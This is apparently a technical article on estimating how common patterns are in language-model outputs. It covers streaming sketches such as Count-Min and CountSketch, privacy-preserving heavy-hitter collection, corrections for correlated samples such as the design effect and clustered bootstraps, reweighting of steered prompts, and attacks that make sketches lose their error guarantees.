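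For an error of at most εn with a failure probability of δ, the sketch therefore needs e/ε columns and ln(1/δ) rows, both rounded up. With ε = 0.1% and δ = 1%, that is 2,719 columns and 5 rows, or 13,595 counters. At 8 bytes each, they take up about 109 kilobytes, however long the stream is. Using e minimises the number of counters, but a whole number in its place works almost as well. *An Iconic Heavy Hitter Algorithm Made Private* (2025) states the bound with 2/ε columns, which gives 2,000 columns and 7 rows.

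Misra–Gries achieves the same error with 999 counters and the names of the items they count, and its error bound always holds. Count-Min's 1% failure probability also applies to each query separately. If an analyst looks up a million items, thousands of the estimates could be off by more than 0.1% of the stream. Keeping all million estimates within that bound, with 99% probability, takes 19 rows.

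As with Misra–Gries, the errors are often smaller than the bound when a few items dominate the stream, here because most counters include none of those items. In the running example, tail patterns add about two to pattern C's counter in a typical row. The average error is higher, at 3.6, because there is a small chance that C shares its counter with A, which would add 3,000. Taking the minimum across rows removes that error unless C collides with A or another common pattern in every row.

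Cormode and Muthukrishnan, in *Summarizing and Mining Skewed Data Streams*, calculate how large a sketch must be when the rth most common item has a count proportional to 1/r^z. When z is above 1, the size needed for an error of ε grows with 1/ε^(1/z) instead of 1/ε. For z = 2 and ε = 0.1%, the factor falls from 1,000 to about 32.

### CountSketch

Collisions in Count-Min always push estimates up. In *Finding Frequent Items in Data Streams*, Charikar, Chen and Farach-Colton describe CountSketch, which they designed so that the errors from collisions cancel on average. A second hash function in each row gives every item a sign, +1 or −1, and the program adds that sign to the item's counter instead of adding 1. To estimate a count, the program multiplies each of the item's counters by the item's sign in that row and takes the median of the results.

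In row 1 of the example, b occurs twice and shares a counter with c, which occurs once. If b and c have the same sign, the row gives an estimate of 3 for each. If they have opposite signs, it gives 1 for b and −1 for c. The two cases are equally likely, so the estimates average to the true counts, 2 for b and 1 for c.

The estimate from a single row can still be far off. Its typical error is at most about √(F₂/w), where F₂ is the sum of all the items' squared counts and w is the number of columns. Taking the median across rows removes the worst errors, such as those from a collision with pattern A, while even one such error would badly distort the mean.

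*Forty years of frequent items* (Nelson, 2022) gives a short proof. A row's estimate can be wrong because the item collides with one of the k most common items, or because collisions with the rest add up instead of cancelling. With 6k columns, each problem has a probability of at most 1/6, so a row's estimate is good at least two-thirds of the time. The median is good whenever more than half of the rows are, and its chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of rows.

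CountSketch's advantage over Count-Min is largest when there are few columns and a long tail. With 100 columns, the 6,000 tail outputs in the running example add about 60 to each Count-Min counter. In CountSketch, they mostly cancel out, leaving a typical error of about 11 in either direction. For pattern C, which has a count of 200, the error is about 30% with Count-Min and 6% with CountSketch.

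### Two kinds of threshold

So far, a heavy hitter has been an item whose count is at least a fraction φ of the total. CountSketch can also find items whose count is at least a fraction φ of √F₂, the square root of the sum of the squared counts. This root is never larger than the total, so every item that passes the first test also passes the second. When the stream has a long tail, the root can be much smaller than the total.

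*New Algorithms for Heavy Hitters in Data Streams* (Woodruff, 2016) illustrates this with a stream in which one item occurs √N times and all the others occur once. If N is a million, one item occurs 1,000 times and 999,999 others occur once each. The counts add up to about a million, but the square root of the sum of their squares is only 1,414. The table compares the two thresholds at φ = 5% for this stream and for pattern C in the running example.

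| Item | Count | 5% of the total | 5% of the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern C | 200 | 500 | 156 |
| The repeated item among a million | 1,000 | 50,050 | 71 |

Both items pass the second test and fail the first. An analyst could also find the repeated item by lowering the first threshold to 0.1% of the total, but guaranteeing that would take about 1,000 counters, and more as the stream grows. CountSketch needs far fewer columns. With 1,000 columns, its typical error for the repeated item is about 32. In a Count-Min sketch of the same width, the other items would add about 1,000 to every counter, doubling the repeated item's estimate.

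The difference can be just as large in real data. In *Differentially Private L_2-Heavy Hitters in the Sliding Window Model*, Blocki, Lee and colleagues (2023) report that, in a set of about 70 million Yahoo! passwords, only one password had a count of at least 1/500 of the total, while 3,972 had counts of at least 1/500 of the root.

The second threshold doesn't correspond to a share of outputs. Up to 1/φ² items can pass it, which is 10,000 at φ = 1%, and some may be very rare. It is useful for finding items that stand out from a long tail, such as a sentence that recurs 1,000 times among a million different ones. It is the wrong test for deciding whether a pattern reaches 1% of users. Using cubes or higher powers would pick out still rarer items, but Nelson explains that the memory would have to grow as a power of the number of possible items.

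### Recovering the names

A sketch can estimate the count of any given item, but it doesn't store the items themselves. If the analyst has a list of candidates, such as every word in a dictionary, the program can look up each one. Otherwise it has to record candidates while it reads the stream.

The usual method is to estimate an item's count each time it arrives and keep its name if the estimate is above φ times the number of items read so far. The program drops the name if the estimate is later below this threshold. With Count-Min, this can't miss a heavy hitter if the stream only adds items. The threshold never falls, so an item can cross it only by occurring again, and the program checks it then.

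This argument fails when the program also removes items, because removals lower the threshold, and an item could then become a heavy hitter without occurring again. Cormode and Muthukrishnan solve this by searching through groups of items. If each item has a 32-bit number, the program keeps 32 sketches. The first counts items by their first bit, the second by their first two bits, and so on. To find the heavy hitters, the program starts with the two halves of the number range, discards any half whose estimate is too low, splits the rest in two, and repeats.

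At φ = 1%, at most 100 groups at each level can have a true share of 1% or more. If the estimates are accurate, the search needs about 200 lookups per level, or 6,400 in total, instead of one for each of 4.3 billion possible items. It also requires 32 times as many counters and updates.

### Removing data and comparing models

Each counter in a sketch is a sum, so the program can remove a faulty batch of outputs by reading the batch again and subtracting 1 wherever it had added 1. The result is exactly the sketch it would have produced without that batch. The program can also add together sketches from different machines if they have the same size and hash functions.

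This flexibility requires more memory. Velusamy and Yu (2025) report in *Optimally detecting uniformly-distributed ℓ_2 heavy hitters in data streams* that Count-Min needs more bits than Misra–Gries by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the stream's length. No method that allows arbitrary removals can avoid this factor.

Removing data also requires knowing what to remove, which makes moving time windows difficult. If a team wants counts for the last seven days, the sketch doesn't record which part of each counter is eight days old. The easiest solution is to keep one sketch per day and add the latest seven together. A window that moves with every new item needs a more complicated method. Blocki and colleagues describe a method that starts new sketches at different times and uses the sketch that began just before the window. That sketch may list items that occurred only before the window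 began, so the program also keeps a separate approximate count of each candidate's recent occurrences.

The most interesting use for model outputs is comparing two models. Charikar and colleagues developed the method for search engines, to find the queries whose popularity had changed most between two periods:

1. The program reads the first set of items and subtracts each item's sign from its counters.
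2. It reads the second set and adds the signs, so each counter now reflects only differences.
3. It reads both sets again, keeps the items with the largest estimated differences, and counts those items exactly.

Patterns that the models share mostly cancel. If both models use a phrase 3,000 times, it adds nothing to the combined sketch, and the error depends on the squares of the differences between the two models' counts instead of the squares of the counts. The two sets should contain the same number of outputs, or the program should rescale one of them.

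CountSketch's median estimate works unchanged for negative differences. Count-Min has to replace the minimum with a median, because a collision with a negative difference can make an estimate too low. The error that its guarantee permits also triples, and a failure probability of 1% rises to 32% unless the analyst adds rows.

A large difference in counts can be due to chance. If pattern A has a share of 30% in both models, its counts in two sets of 10,000 independent samples will typically differ by about 65. The method also ranks absolute changes, so a phrase that goes from 3,000 to 3,400 ranks above one that goes from 0 to 300, even though the second change may well be more interesting to someone studying a new model. Charikar and colleagues left open the problem of finding the largest percentage changes.

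### Learned frequency estimation

The worst errors come from collisions with common items, so it helps to identify these items in advance. *Learning-Based Heavy Hitters and Flow Frequency Estimation in Streams* (Shahout and Mitzenmacher, 2024) describes an earlier method by Hsu and colleagues that uses a machine-learning model to do this. Items the model predicts will be common get their own counters, and the rest go into an ordinary sketch.

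*Optimized Learned Count-Min Sketch* (2025) divides the remaining items among several sketches according to their predicted frequency. It splits a fixed amount of memory between the sketches to minimise an upper bound on the chance of a large error. Its estimates are still never too low. *Fast Construction of Learned Count-Min Sketch via Ternary Search* (2026) focuses on reducing the time needed to set up a learned sketch.

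*Learning-based Sketches for Frequency Estimation in Data Streams without Ground Truth* (2024) gets more information out of the counters by treating each one as an equation. In the Count-Min example, row 1 shows that a occurred 4 times, and row 2 shows that a and c together occurred 5 times, so c occurred once, although the usual estimate is 3. The method requires knowing which items were in the stream.

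Shahout and Mitzenmacher apply predictions to Space-Saving, where mistakes are more dangerous because a program that ignored every item predicted to be rare could miss a heavy hitter completely. Their version records the items it ignores and starts counting any that keep appearing. In their tests on internet traffic and web searches, it found up to 24% more of the heavy hitters than ordinary Space-Saving and reduced the typical error by up to 34%.

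For model outputs, the common patterns of the previous release could serve as predictions. But a pattern new to the current release would have to share its counters with other patterns, so the estimates would be least accurate for the patterns that changed most.

### When exact counting is enough

A million short answers don't need a sketch, because even if every answer is different and takes up 100 bytes with its count, the exact table is only 100 megabytes. In the running example, a sketch would be larger than the exact table. The 10,000 samples contain about 3,500 different patterns, while the Count-Min sketch for an error of 0.1% has 13,595 counters.

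Phrases take much more space. Ten billion words of generated stories contain almost ten billion five-word runs. If half are distinct, and each needs an 8-byte code and a 4-byte count, a table of them takes 60 gigabytes. To find the runs that appear in at least 1% of 500-word stories, with an error of a tenth of that threshold, Count-Min needs about 1.35 million columns. With 27 rows, enough to look up all five billion runs reliably, the sketch takes about 290 megabytes.

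That saving alone doesn't justify a sketch, because Space-Saving would need only about 496,000 counters for the same error. Counting phrases exactly in a random sample of the stories may be easier still. Measuring a 1% share to within a tenth of its value takes about 38,000 stories, whose 19 million five-word runs fit in a laptop's memory. Sampling is less attractive for rarer phrases, because measuring a 0.01% share with the same relative precision takes about 3.8 million of the 20 million stories.

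Researchers who study phrases in very large collections often build an exact index instead of a sketch. *Infini-gram* (2024) looks up the count of a phrase of any length in collections of up to a trillion tokens. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) used an index with phrase frequencies to compare generated text with training data, and found that phrases of more than four tokens were less likely to be new in model outputs than in human text. Such an index takes more storage than a sketch, but its counts have no collision errors.

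Published uses of sketches on model outputs are hard to find. Velusamy and Yu mention heavy hitters in language-model research, but only as a way to speed up attention. *LLM-Sketch* (2025) uses a language model to improve a sketch of network traffic. The case for sketching model outputs therefore rests mostly on results from other kinds of data.

Hash-based sketches are most useful to a company whose outputs are spread across many servers that can't keep full logs. If 100 servers each send a 109-kilobyte sketch every day, the company receives about 11 megabytes. It can then combine the sketches from any set of days or servers and compare one release with another. If it only needs a daily list of common phrases, merged Misra–Gries summaries are smaller and more reliable.

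### Collecting common items privately

A company may also want to know which outputs its users commonly receive without seeing what any individual received. Leaving names out of a sketch doesn't provide this privacy, because anyone with the hash functions can look up a guessed phrase, and a Count-Min estimate of 0 proves that the phrase never occurred. Exact tables have a similar problem. *The COUNT* (2026) warns that counts of long, rare phrases can reveal fragments of the original text.

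The usual standard is differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. Zhu, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) meet this standard in *Federated Heavy Hitters Discovery with Differential Privacy* by building common words one letter at a time. In each round, the server asks a random group of users to vote for the next letter of their word. Users vote only if the earlier letters have already been accepted, and the server keeps only the beginnings that get enough votes.

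In the paper's example, 20 users each have one word. Four have "sun", four have "moon", three have "star", and the rest each have a unique word. In each round, the server asks ten randomly chosen users and requires two votes. It finds "sun" and "moon" but loses "star" in the fourth round, because it asks fewer than two of the three users who have that word. The random selection and the minimum number of votes provide the privacy, so nobody has to add noise to the data. With at least 10,000 users and words of up to ten letters, adding one user changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 7.4, apart from a tiny chance of failure.

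Zhu and colleagues tested the method on 1.6 million tweets and found nearly all of the 200 most common words. They compared it with an Apple method in which each user's device adds noise to its data before sending it. The server then uses sketches to find common fragments and joins them into words. Adding noise on every device means users don't have to trust the server, but it also hides more of the pattern.

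Other methods rely on encryption. Educated Guesswork's *Privacy Preserving Measurement 4* describes STAR, in which a server can decrypt a value only after enough users have submitted it. In another design, each user splits a value between two servers, which together can count how many values start with a given sequence of bits but can't read individual values. This design took just under an hour to find the 200 most common strings from 400,000 users.

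All of these methods count exact strings, so each user's device would have to label the outputs before the methods could be used to find common ideas or behaviours. The company couldn't read the outputs to check those labels.

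## What can correlated samples show about a model?

Correlation between samples weakens a count as evidence about the model, even though the count itself is still correct. If a pattern appears in 1,500 of 5,000 outputs, its sample share is 30% however the outputs were produced. But if all 5,000 came from 100 prompts, they may provide no more information about how the model behaves on other prompts than 320 independent outputs would.

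### Where correlation comes from

Samples are positively correlated when finding a pattern in one makes it more likely that another has it. This usually happens because the samples share something.

| Source | Example | What is independent |
|---|---|---|
| Many samples per prompt | 50 stories from one prompt about the sea all contain a lighthouse | Prompts |
| Prompts from one template | "Describe a doctor in Paris" and "Describe a doctor in Rome" | Templates |
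| Steps within one transcript | An agent retries the same click 200 times | Runs |
| Continuations of one opening | A program writes one opening and continues it 50 times to save computation | Openings |
| Agents that exchange messages | One agent posts a trick and the others copy it | Whole groups of agents |

A template can produce many prompts, and each prompt can produce many outputs, so analysts should group outputs by the broadest source they share. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) puts a prompt, its paraphrases and all their outputs in one cluster. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes an extreme case, a test set with 17,942 rows built from nine sentences.

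### How much correlated samples are worth

The design effect measures how much correlation increases the variance of an estimate. Leslie Kish proposed it in 1965 for surveys, where people who live near each other often give similar answers.

Suppose an analyst picks k prompts at random and draws m samples from each, for a total of n = km. If a pattern has a population share of p, the yes-or-no label for each output has variance σ² = p(1 − p). Let ρ be the correlation between the labels of two outputs from the same prompt. The number of outputs with the pattern on one prompt then has variance

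mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first term is the variance of m separate labels, and the second adds the covariance of every pair, counted in both orders. The prompts are independent, so their variances add up to nσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. With independent samples, the total would be nσ². The design effect is the ratio of the first total to the second, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, and the effective sample size is n divided by the design effect.

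With 100 prompts, 50 samples each and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the 5,000 outputs show how common a pattern is about as precisely as 320 independent ones would. A 95% confidence interval widens by a factor of the square root of the design effect. For a pattern that appears in 30% of outputs, the margin of error grows from ±1.3 to ±5.0 percentage points.

ρ is also the fraction of the labels' variance that comes from differences between prompts, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026). It is 0 if the pattern is equally common on every prompt and 1 if each prompt either always or never produces it. Different patterns in the same outputs can therefore have different effective sample sizes. A stock phrase that turns up everywhere has a low ρ, while a plot that appears only in stories about the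 sea has a high one.

*Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026) measured ρ for a real output pattern, whether a response names a person. Żatuchin, who works for the company Rankfor.AI, asked four models to recommend estate agents, car sellers and insurance brokers. Each of the 120 prompts received 20 responses, five per model. With ρ = 0.258, the 2,400 responses were equivalent to 407 independent ones.

The correction also weakened the study's evidence for an effect of language. Across nine matched pairs of prompts, 36.7% of responses named someone when the question was in English and 15.6% when it was in the local language. An ordinary test that treats the 360 responses as independent would give a p-value of about 0.000005. After correcting for clustering, Żatuchin reports 0.074, which isn't significant at the 5% level.

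None of this matters if the analyst only wants to know about the prompts in the sample. Outputs from separate conversations are independent once the prompt is fixed, so in the 100-prompt example the margin for those exact prompts is only ±1.1 points. *New Report*, published in 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, makes the same distinction for test scores. It calls a model's accuracy on the questions in a test "benchmark accuracy" and its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy", and each needs its own interval.

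### More prompts or more samples per prompt?

As the number of samples m from one prompt grows, their effective sample size approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.3, samples from one prompt are equivalent to at most 3.3 independent outputs, however many the analyst draws.

| Prompts | Samples per prompt | Outputs | Effective sample size at ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270 |
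| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 318 |
| 100 | 500 | 50,000 | 332 |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 1,351 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The limit can be much lower. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated the same items ten times, and on one dataset the ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Questions built from templates can be just as repetitive. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each rule. Answers to questions from the same rule correlate at 0.90 on average, so the whole test gives as much information as about 130 independent questions.

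*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) shows that one response per prompt gives the lowest variance when the number of responses is fixed and new prompts require no extra resources. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared ways to allocate a fixed number of calls on a multiple-choice test. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding new questions first and then new wordings.

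Using more prompts also makes the analyst less likely to miss a pattern. Suppose a pattern appears in every output on 1% of prompts and nowhere else. An analyst with 100 random prompts has a 37% chance of missing it, whether each prompt gets one sample or a thousand. In the worst case, finding every pattern with a share of at least 1% therefore takes about 760 prompts, rather than the about 760 samples given earlier.

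Repeated samples still help the analyst tell whether a pattern appears occasionally on every prompt or constantly on a few, which is impossible with one response per prompt. They also help when comparing two models on the same prompts, because much of the variation between prompts cancels out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates that such a comparison on a coding test with 164 problems can detect a difference of about 8 points with one answer per problem, and 2 to 4 points after averaging many answers.

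### How one prompt can create a dominant pattern

The pooled share, the fraction of all outputs that show a pattern, gives more weight to prompts with more samples. Suppose an analyst draws 50 samples from each of 99 prompts and 550 from one other prompt, perhaps while debugging it. The table shows three patterns that look almost equally common in the 5,500 outputs.

| Where the pattern appears | Pooled share | Average share per prompt | Prompts affected |
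|---|---|---|---|
| Every output on the prompt with 550 samples | 10% | 1% | 1 of 100 |
| One in ten outputs on every prompt | 10% | 10% | nearly all |
| Every output on ten of the other prompts | 9.1% | 10% | 10 of 100 |

The first pattern is a quirk of one prompt. The second is a general habit of the model, and the third probably depends on something the ten prompts have in common. Estimating what users will see requires weighting the prompts by how often users send them. The pooled share does this only if each prompt's share of the samples matches its share of real use.

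The extra samples also make the pooled share a less precise estimate for other prompts. When prompts have different numbers of samples, m in the design effect should be the average number of samples per prompt, weighted by outputs, which is the sum of the squared sample counts divided by n. Here it is 100, while the ordinary average is 55. At ρ = 0.3, the effective sample size falls from 318 to 179, even though the analyst has 500 more outputs. Averaging each prompt's share avoids this loss.

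The number of prompts on which a pattern appears depends on how many samples each prompt gets. If the pattern has a 1% chance of appearing in any output, it will appear on about 5% of prompts with five samples each, and on about 39% with 50 samples each. A report that gives the number of affected prompts should therefore also give the number of samples per prompt.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a case where readers can't calculate the share of harmful responses from the share of prompts that produced one. In its report on Claude 2, Anthropic says that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic drew five responses per prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 were harmful. The share could be anywhere from 0.24%, if each of the four prompts produced one harmful response, to 1.2%, if each produced five.

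### Clustered standard errors

A clustered standard error allows for correlation within prompts without requiring an estimate of ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for test questions that come in related groups. For the pooled share of a pattern, the calculation has four steps:

1. Calculate the pooled share.
2. For each prompt, multiply the number of samples by the pooled share to get the expected count, and subtract it from the actual count.
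3. Square these differences and add them up.
4. Take the square root and divide by the total number of outputs.

Suppose a pattern appears in all 50 outputs on 5 of 100 prompts and nowhere else, so its pooled share is 5%. The expected count is 2.5 per prompt. The observed count differs from this by 47.5 on each of the five affected prompts and by −2.5 on each of the other 95, which gives a standard error of 2.2 points. The 95% interval runs from 0.7% to 9.3%, while an interval that assumes all outputs are independent runs from 4.4% to 5.6%.

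With only five affected prompts, the usual normal approximation is rough. Because each prompt's samples either all show the pattern or none do, the analyst can instead calculate an exact binomial interval for 5 prompts out of 100, which runs from 1.6% to 11.3%.

The size of the correction is hard to guess. Miller compared clustered and unclustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large on DROP, which has many questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in several languages.

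*LUCID* (2026) extends the method to regressions on the steps of a model's reasoning, adding up each problem's contributions before estimating the variance. NIST recommends mixed models, which separately estimate the variation between questions and within them. They can give narrower intervals but rely on more assumptions.

### Resampling whole prompts or transcripts

The cluster bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. With 100 prompts, a program draws 100 of them at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the outputs of each prompt it draws, recalculates the share, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the recalculated shares form the interval. For agent data, the program draws whole transcripts, or whole tasks if several runs attempted the same task. The software library *evalci* (2026) offers this kind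 of resampling, and Parikh resampled whole categories in the one-word census for the same reason.

The bootstrap also works for results that have no simple formula, such as a pattern's rank. If a pattern comes first in nearly all the resamples, its lead probably doesn't depend on a few prompts.

Both methods become unreliable with few clusters, because they estimate the variation between clusters from the clusters in the sample. *GYROval* (2026) cites a rule of thumb of at least 50 clusters and reports that, with 11 to 20 clusters, tests designed for a 5% false positive rate have an actual rate of 8% to 12%. A correction called the wild cluster bootstrap can help. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) used it on 22 clusters, and the p-value of its main result rose from 0.0002 to 0.0018.

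*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tests how often 95% intervals contain the true score. Its datasets include GSM-Symbolic, which has many variants of each school mathematics question, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks from 12 code repositories.

| Sample | Intervals that assume independence | Cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 problems from 100 templates | 99% | 98% |
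| 100 problems from 20 templates | 69% | 93% |
| 100 problems from 10 templates | 51% | 85% |
| 40 coding tasks from 1 repository | 83% | 0% |

The bootstrap fails with one repository because every resample contains the same 40 tasks, so the interval has no width. Qiu got much better results by estimating ρ from other data and widening the ordinary intervals by a factor of the square root of the design effect. On samples with few sources, the widened intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time. The estimate of ρ has to come from similar data because ρ was about 0.74 for the mathematics templates and 0.03 for the repositories, and it also varied between models.

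A high ρ doesn't explain why the clusters differ. In another test, Qiu grouped mathematics problems by subject and difficulty and found ρ = 0.40, but the excess variation disappeared when every sample had the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels. An analyst who finds large differences between prompts should therefore check whether topic or length explains them.

### Bounds for sequences

Some mathematical bounds allow each sample in a sequence to depend on the one before it. They apply to Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. For example, a program could produce a Markov chain by repeatedly asking a model to rewrite a story, showing it only the latest version each time.

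The strength of the dependence is a number λ between 0 and 1, where 0 means the samples are independent. Hoeffding's inequality for independent samples then holds with n replaced by

n(1 − λ)/(1 + λ).

*Hoeffding's lemma for Markov Chains and its applications to statistical learning* (2018) proves this for a very general class of chains. *A short operator proof of Hoeffding inequalities for Markov chains* (Kachaiev, 2026) gives a shorter proof. Suppose each rewrite has a 90% chance of leaving the story unchanged and a 10% chance of producing a fresh one. Then λ = 0.9, and 1,000 rewrites count as about 53 independent stories. Measuring a pattern's share to within one percentage point takes about 350,000 rewrites, compared with 18,400 independent samples.

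Other bounds use the mixing time T, the number of steps a chain needs to get close to its long-run distribution from any starting point. In *Chernoff-Hoeffding Bounds for Markov Chains*, Chung, Lam and colleagues (2012) prove a bound that replaces n with n/T, up to a constant factor. They also show that no bound based only on the mixing time can depend on it more favourably. Their example is a two-state chain that switches with probability 1/T at each step. It stays in its first state for all n steps with probability roughly e^(−n/T), in which case an observer never sees the other state.

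The constants in the bound based on T make it impractical for most samples. In the rewriting example, where T is about 20, estimating a 30% share to within three points requires at least 1.4 million rewrites under this bound, compared with about 39,000 under the bound based on λ. The bound based on T is more useful as a proof that dependent samples eventually give the right answer.

Neither bound suits most agent transcripts. An agent's next step can depend on everything in its transcript, not only on the previous step. Transcripts also have a beginning and an end, so an agent may read files early on and run tests later without settling into a long-run distribution. Even for a real Markov chain, the analyst has to know λ or T, and a chain stuck in one state throughout the sample can look as if it has settled. Treating each transcript as a cluster and collecting more transcripts is usually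 safer.

If 1,000 agents share a message board and 700 use the same trick, they might have discovered it separately, or one might have discovered it and the rest copied it. Because the agents can communicate, all 1,000 belong to one cluster, and no calculation on their transcripts alone can show how often another group would use the trick. The analyst has to run several separate groups and compare them.

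### When the model changes during sampling

If the provider updates the model during sampling, the pooled share becomes a weighted average of the two versions' shares. Suppose a pattern has a share of 30% before an update and 10% after it. If the update comes after 4,000 of 5,000 samples, the expected pooled share is 26%, and if it comes after 1,000, it is 14%. Taking more samples or using a clustered standard error won't make the pooled share describe either version, because the samples come from two different distributions.

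If the model is updated during sampling, an analyst who finishes one prompt before starting the next will test the early prompts on the old version and the later ones on the new version. The effect of the update then looks like a difference between prompts. Mixing samples from all the prompts in random order avoids this. The analyst can then calculate the pattern's share of outputs for each version, provided they saved the date and version of every output.

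The same problem can occur without an update. Żatuchin sent the first 600 requests for OpenAI's model through an interface that couldn't search the web, while the other three models could. Because this was a different system under the same model name, Żatuchin discarded those responses and collected all 600 again. Even then, 23% of the model's responses cited no source, compared with at most about 5% for any other model, so its pooled share may still mix answers based on a web search with answers from memory.

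## Do the counting guarantees hold when later samples depend on earlier results?

Misra–Gries and Space-Saving keep their error limits even when earlier results influence every later item, but Count-Min and CountSketch can lose theirs. If a tester keeps returning to the prompts that gave interesting results, even an exact count no longer measures how common a pattern is in ordinary use.

Later samples usually come to depend on earlier results in one of two ways. A tester may choose the next prompts based on the patterns found so far, which changes the mix of prompts but not the model. Or a company may act on a summary's reports, for example by retraining the model or filtering out overused phrases. The items that the summary counts next then depend on its earlier errors.

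### Correcting for steered prompts

Suppose 10% of ordinary story requests are for stories about the sea. The model puts a lighthouse in 60% of those stories and in 2% of all others, so 7.8% of stories contain one under ordinary use. A tester notices the lighthouses and sets the program to choose sea prompts 80% of the time. Of the next 1,000 stories, about 484 contain a lighthouse. That 48% is correct for the new mix of prompts, but it is about six times the share under ordinary use.

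The tester can recover the ordinary share by weighting each output. The weight is the prompt's probability in ordinary use divided by the probability that the program would select it.

| | Sea prompts | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in ordinary use | 10% | 90% |
| Selection probability | 80% | 20% |
| Weight | 0.125 | 4.5 |
| Lighthouses expected in 1,000 stories | 480 | 4 |
| Weighted count | 60 | 18 |

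The weighted counts add up to 78 in 1,000, or 7.8%. To see why this works, let u(x) be the probability of prompt x in ordinary use, q(x) its selection probability and p(x) the pattern's share on that prompt. The expected weighted result of one draw is

Σ q(x) · [u(x)/q(x)] · p(x) = Σ u(x) p(x),

which is the ordinary share. Because q cancels, the tester can change the selection probabilities after every output, provided each weight uses the probability that applied when the program drew that prompt. The program therefore has to log these probabilities. The tester should also fix the number of samples in advance or use a stopping rule that allows for repeated checks.

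Weighting reduces precision by an amount that depends on the pattern. If every story comes from a new prompt, the 95% margin for lighthouses is ±1.8 points, barely wider than the ±1.7 points from 1,000 ordinary samples. But for a pattern that appears in 5% of the other stories and never in sea stories, the 1,000 steered samples give only as much precision as about 214 ordinary ones, because only 200 of the steered samples could contain it.

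Weighting can't make up for prompts that the program never selects. If the tester switches entirely to sea prompts and finds lighthouses in 60% of the stories, the share across all requests could be anywhere from 6% to 96%, depending on the other 90% of requests. Weighting also fails when nobody knows the selection probabilities, as when a tester writes new prompts by hand on a hunch. The tester can use those outputs to prove that a behaviour exists, but not to estimate how often users meet it.

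As a simple precaution, the tester can keep drawing some prompts, say 20%, at random from ordinary use. Each prompt is then at least a fifth as likely to be selected as it would be in ordinary use, so no weight can exceed 5. The tester can also estimate the share from the random 20% alone.

Sample weights can't correct for a change to the model. If developers retrain it to use fewer lighthouses, the old outputs no longer come from the distribution being tested, so the tester needs new ones.

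### A game between the algorithm and its source

When reports affect the stream, there is a separate question of whether the summary still counts that stream correctly. Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms*, describe the situation as a game. In each round:

1. The source chooses the next item, knowing all earlier items and reports.
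2. The algorithm processes the item and publishes a new report.
3. The source sees the report.

An algorithm is adversarially robust if all its reports are accurate with high probability, whatever the source does. The source could be an attacker or a model whose developers respond to the reports.

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues point out that deterministic algorithms are automatically robust because they are correct on every possible input. Misra–Gries and Space-Saving are two such algorithms, and their error limits hold for every sequence of items.

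The guarantee for a sketch is weaker. Count-Min's proof starts from a fixed stream and shows that only a few choices of hash functions give a bad estimate for it. The proof doesn't apply if the source can use information about the hash functions to choose the stream.

Reports can reveal this information. The earlier Count-Min sketch has 2,719 columns and 5 rows and is designed for an error of at most 0.1% of the stream. Suppose the source receives the sketch's estimate for one target item after every step. It can then send new items, one copy each, until the estimate rises. The estimate is the lowest of the target's five counters, so an item that raises it must share one of those counters. The source sends that item many more times, so that the shared counter is no longer the lowest, and repeats the search until it has a colliding item for every row.

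Finding all five takes roughly 20,000 new items. The source then repeats those five in equal numbers until each of the target's counters holds about a fifth of the stream. The sketch therefore estimates the target's share at 20%, although the target never occurred.

### How many queries CountSketch can survive

CountSketch can fail even if the source receives only a list of common items, without their counts. *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs* (Cohen, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this for the standard estimator, which takes the median across rows. In the paper's setup, each query is a complete set of counts, and the program sketches every set with the same hash functions.

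Each set in the attack contains several very common items, items 1 and 2 with equal, somewhat lower counts, and a tail of other items with random counts of +1 or −1. (Counts can be negative when an analyst subtracts one model's counts from another's.) The list has room for only one of items 1 and 2, and collisions with the tail decide which one is listed. The source saves the tails that kept item 1 off the list, then adds them all to a final set in which item 1 is by far the most common item. Each saved tail tends to lower the estimate for item 1, and together they lower it so much that the program leaves item 1 off the list.

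The number of queries the attack needs is proportional to the number of rows. In simulations, about five queries per row made the accumulated error as large as the ordinary noise, and about 80 per row made it four times as large. If the source had to fix all its inputs in advance, the number of queries the sketch could answer would grow exponentially with the number of rows. *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier* (2025) lists similarly small attacks on the standard estimators of two other sketches, the AMS sketch and the Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform.

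Cohen, Lyu and colleagues also propose an estimator that is harder to attack. It uses the signs of an item's counters instead of their median, and adds noise so that each report reveals less about the hash functions. It needs roughly k√m memory to find k heavy hitters in each of m queries, so doubling the memory allows about four times as many queries.

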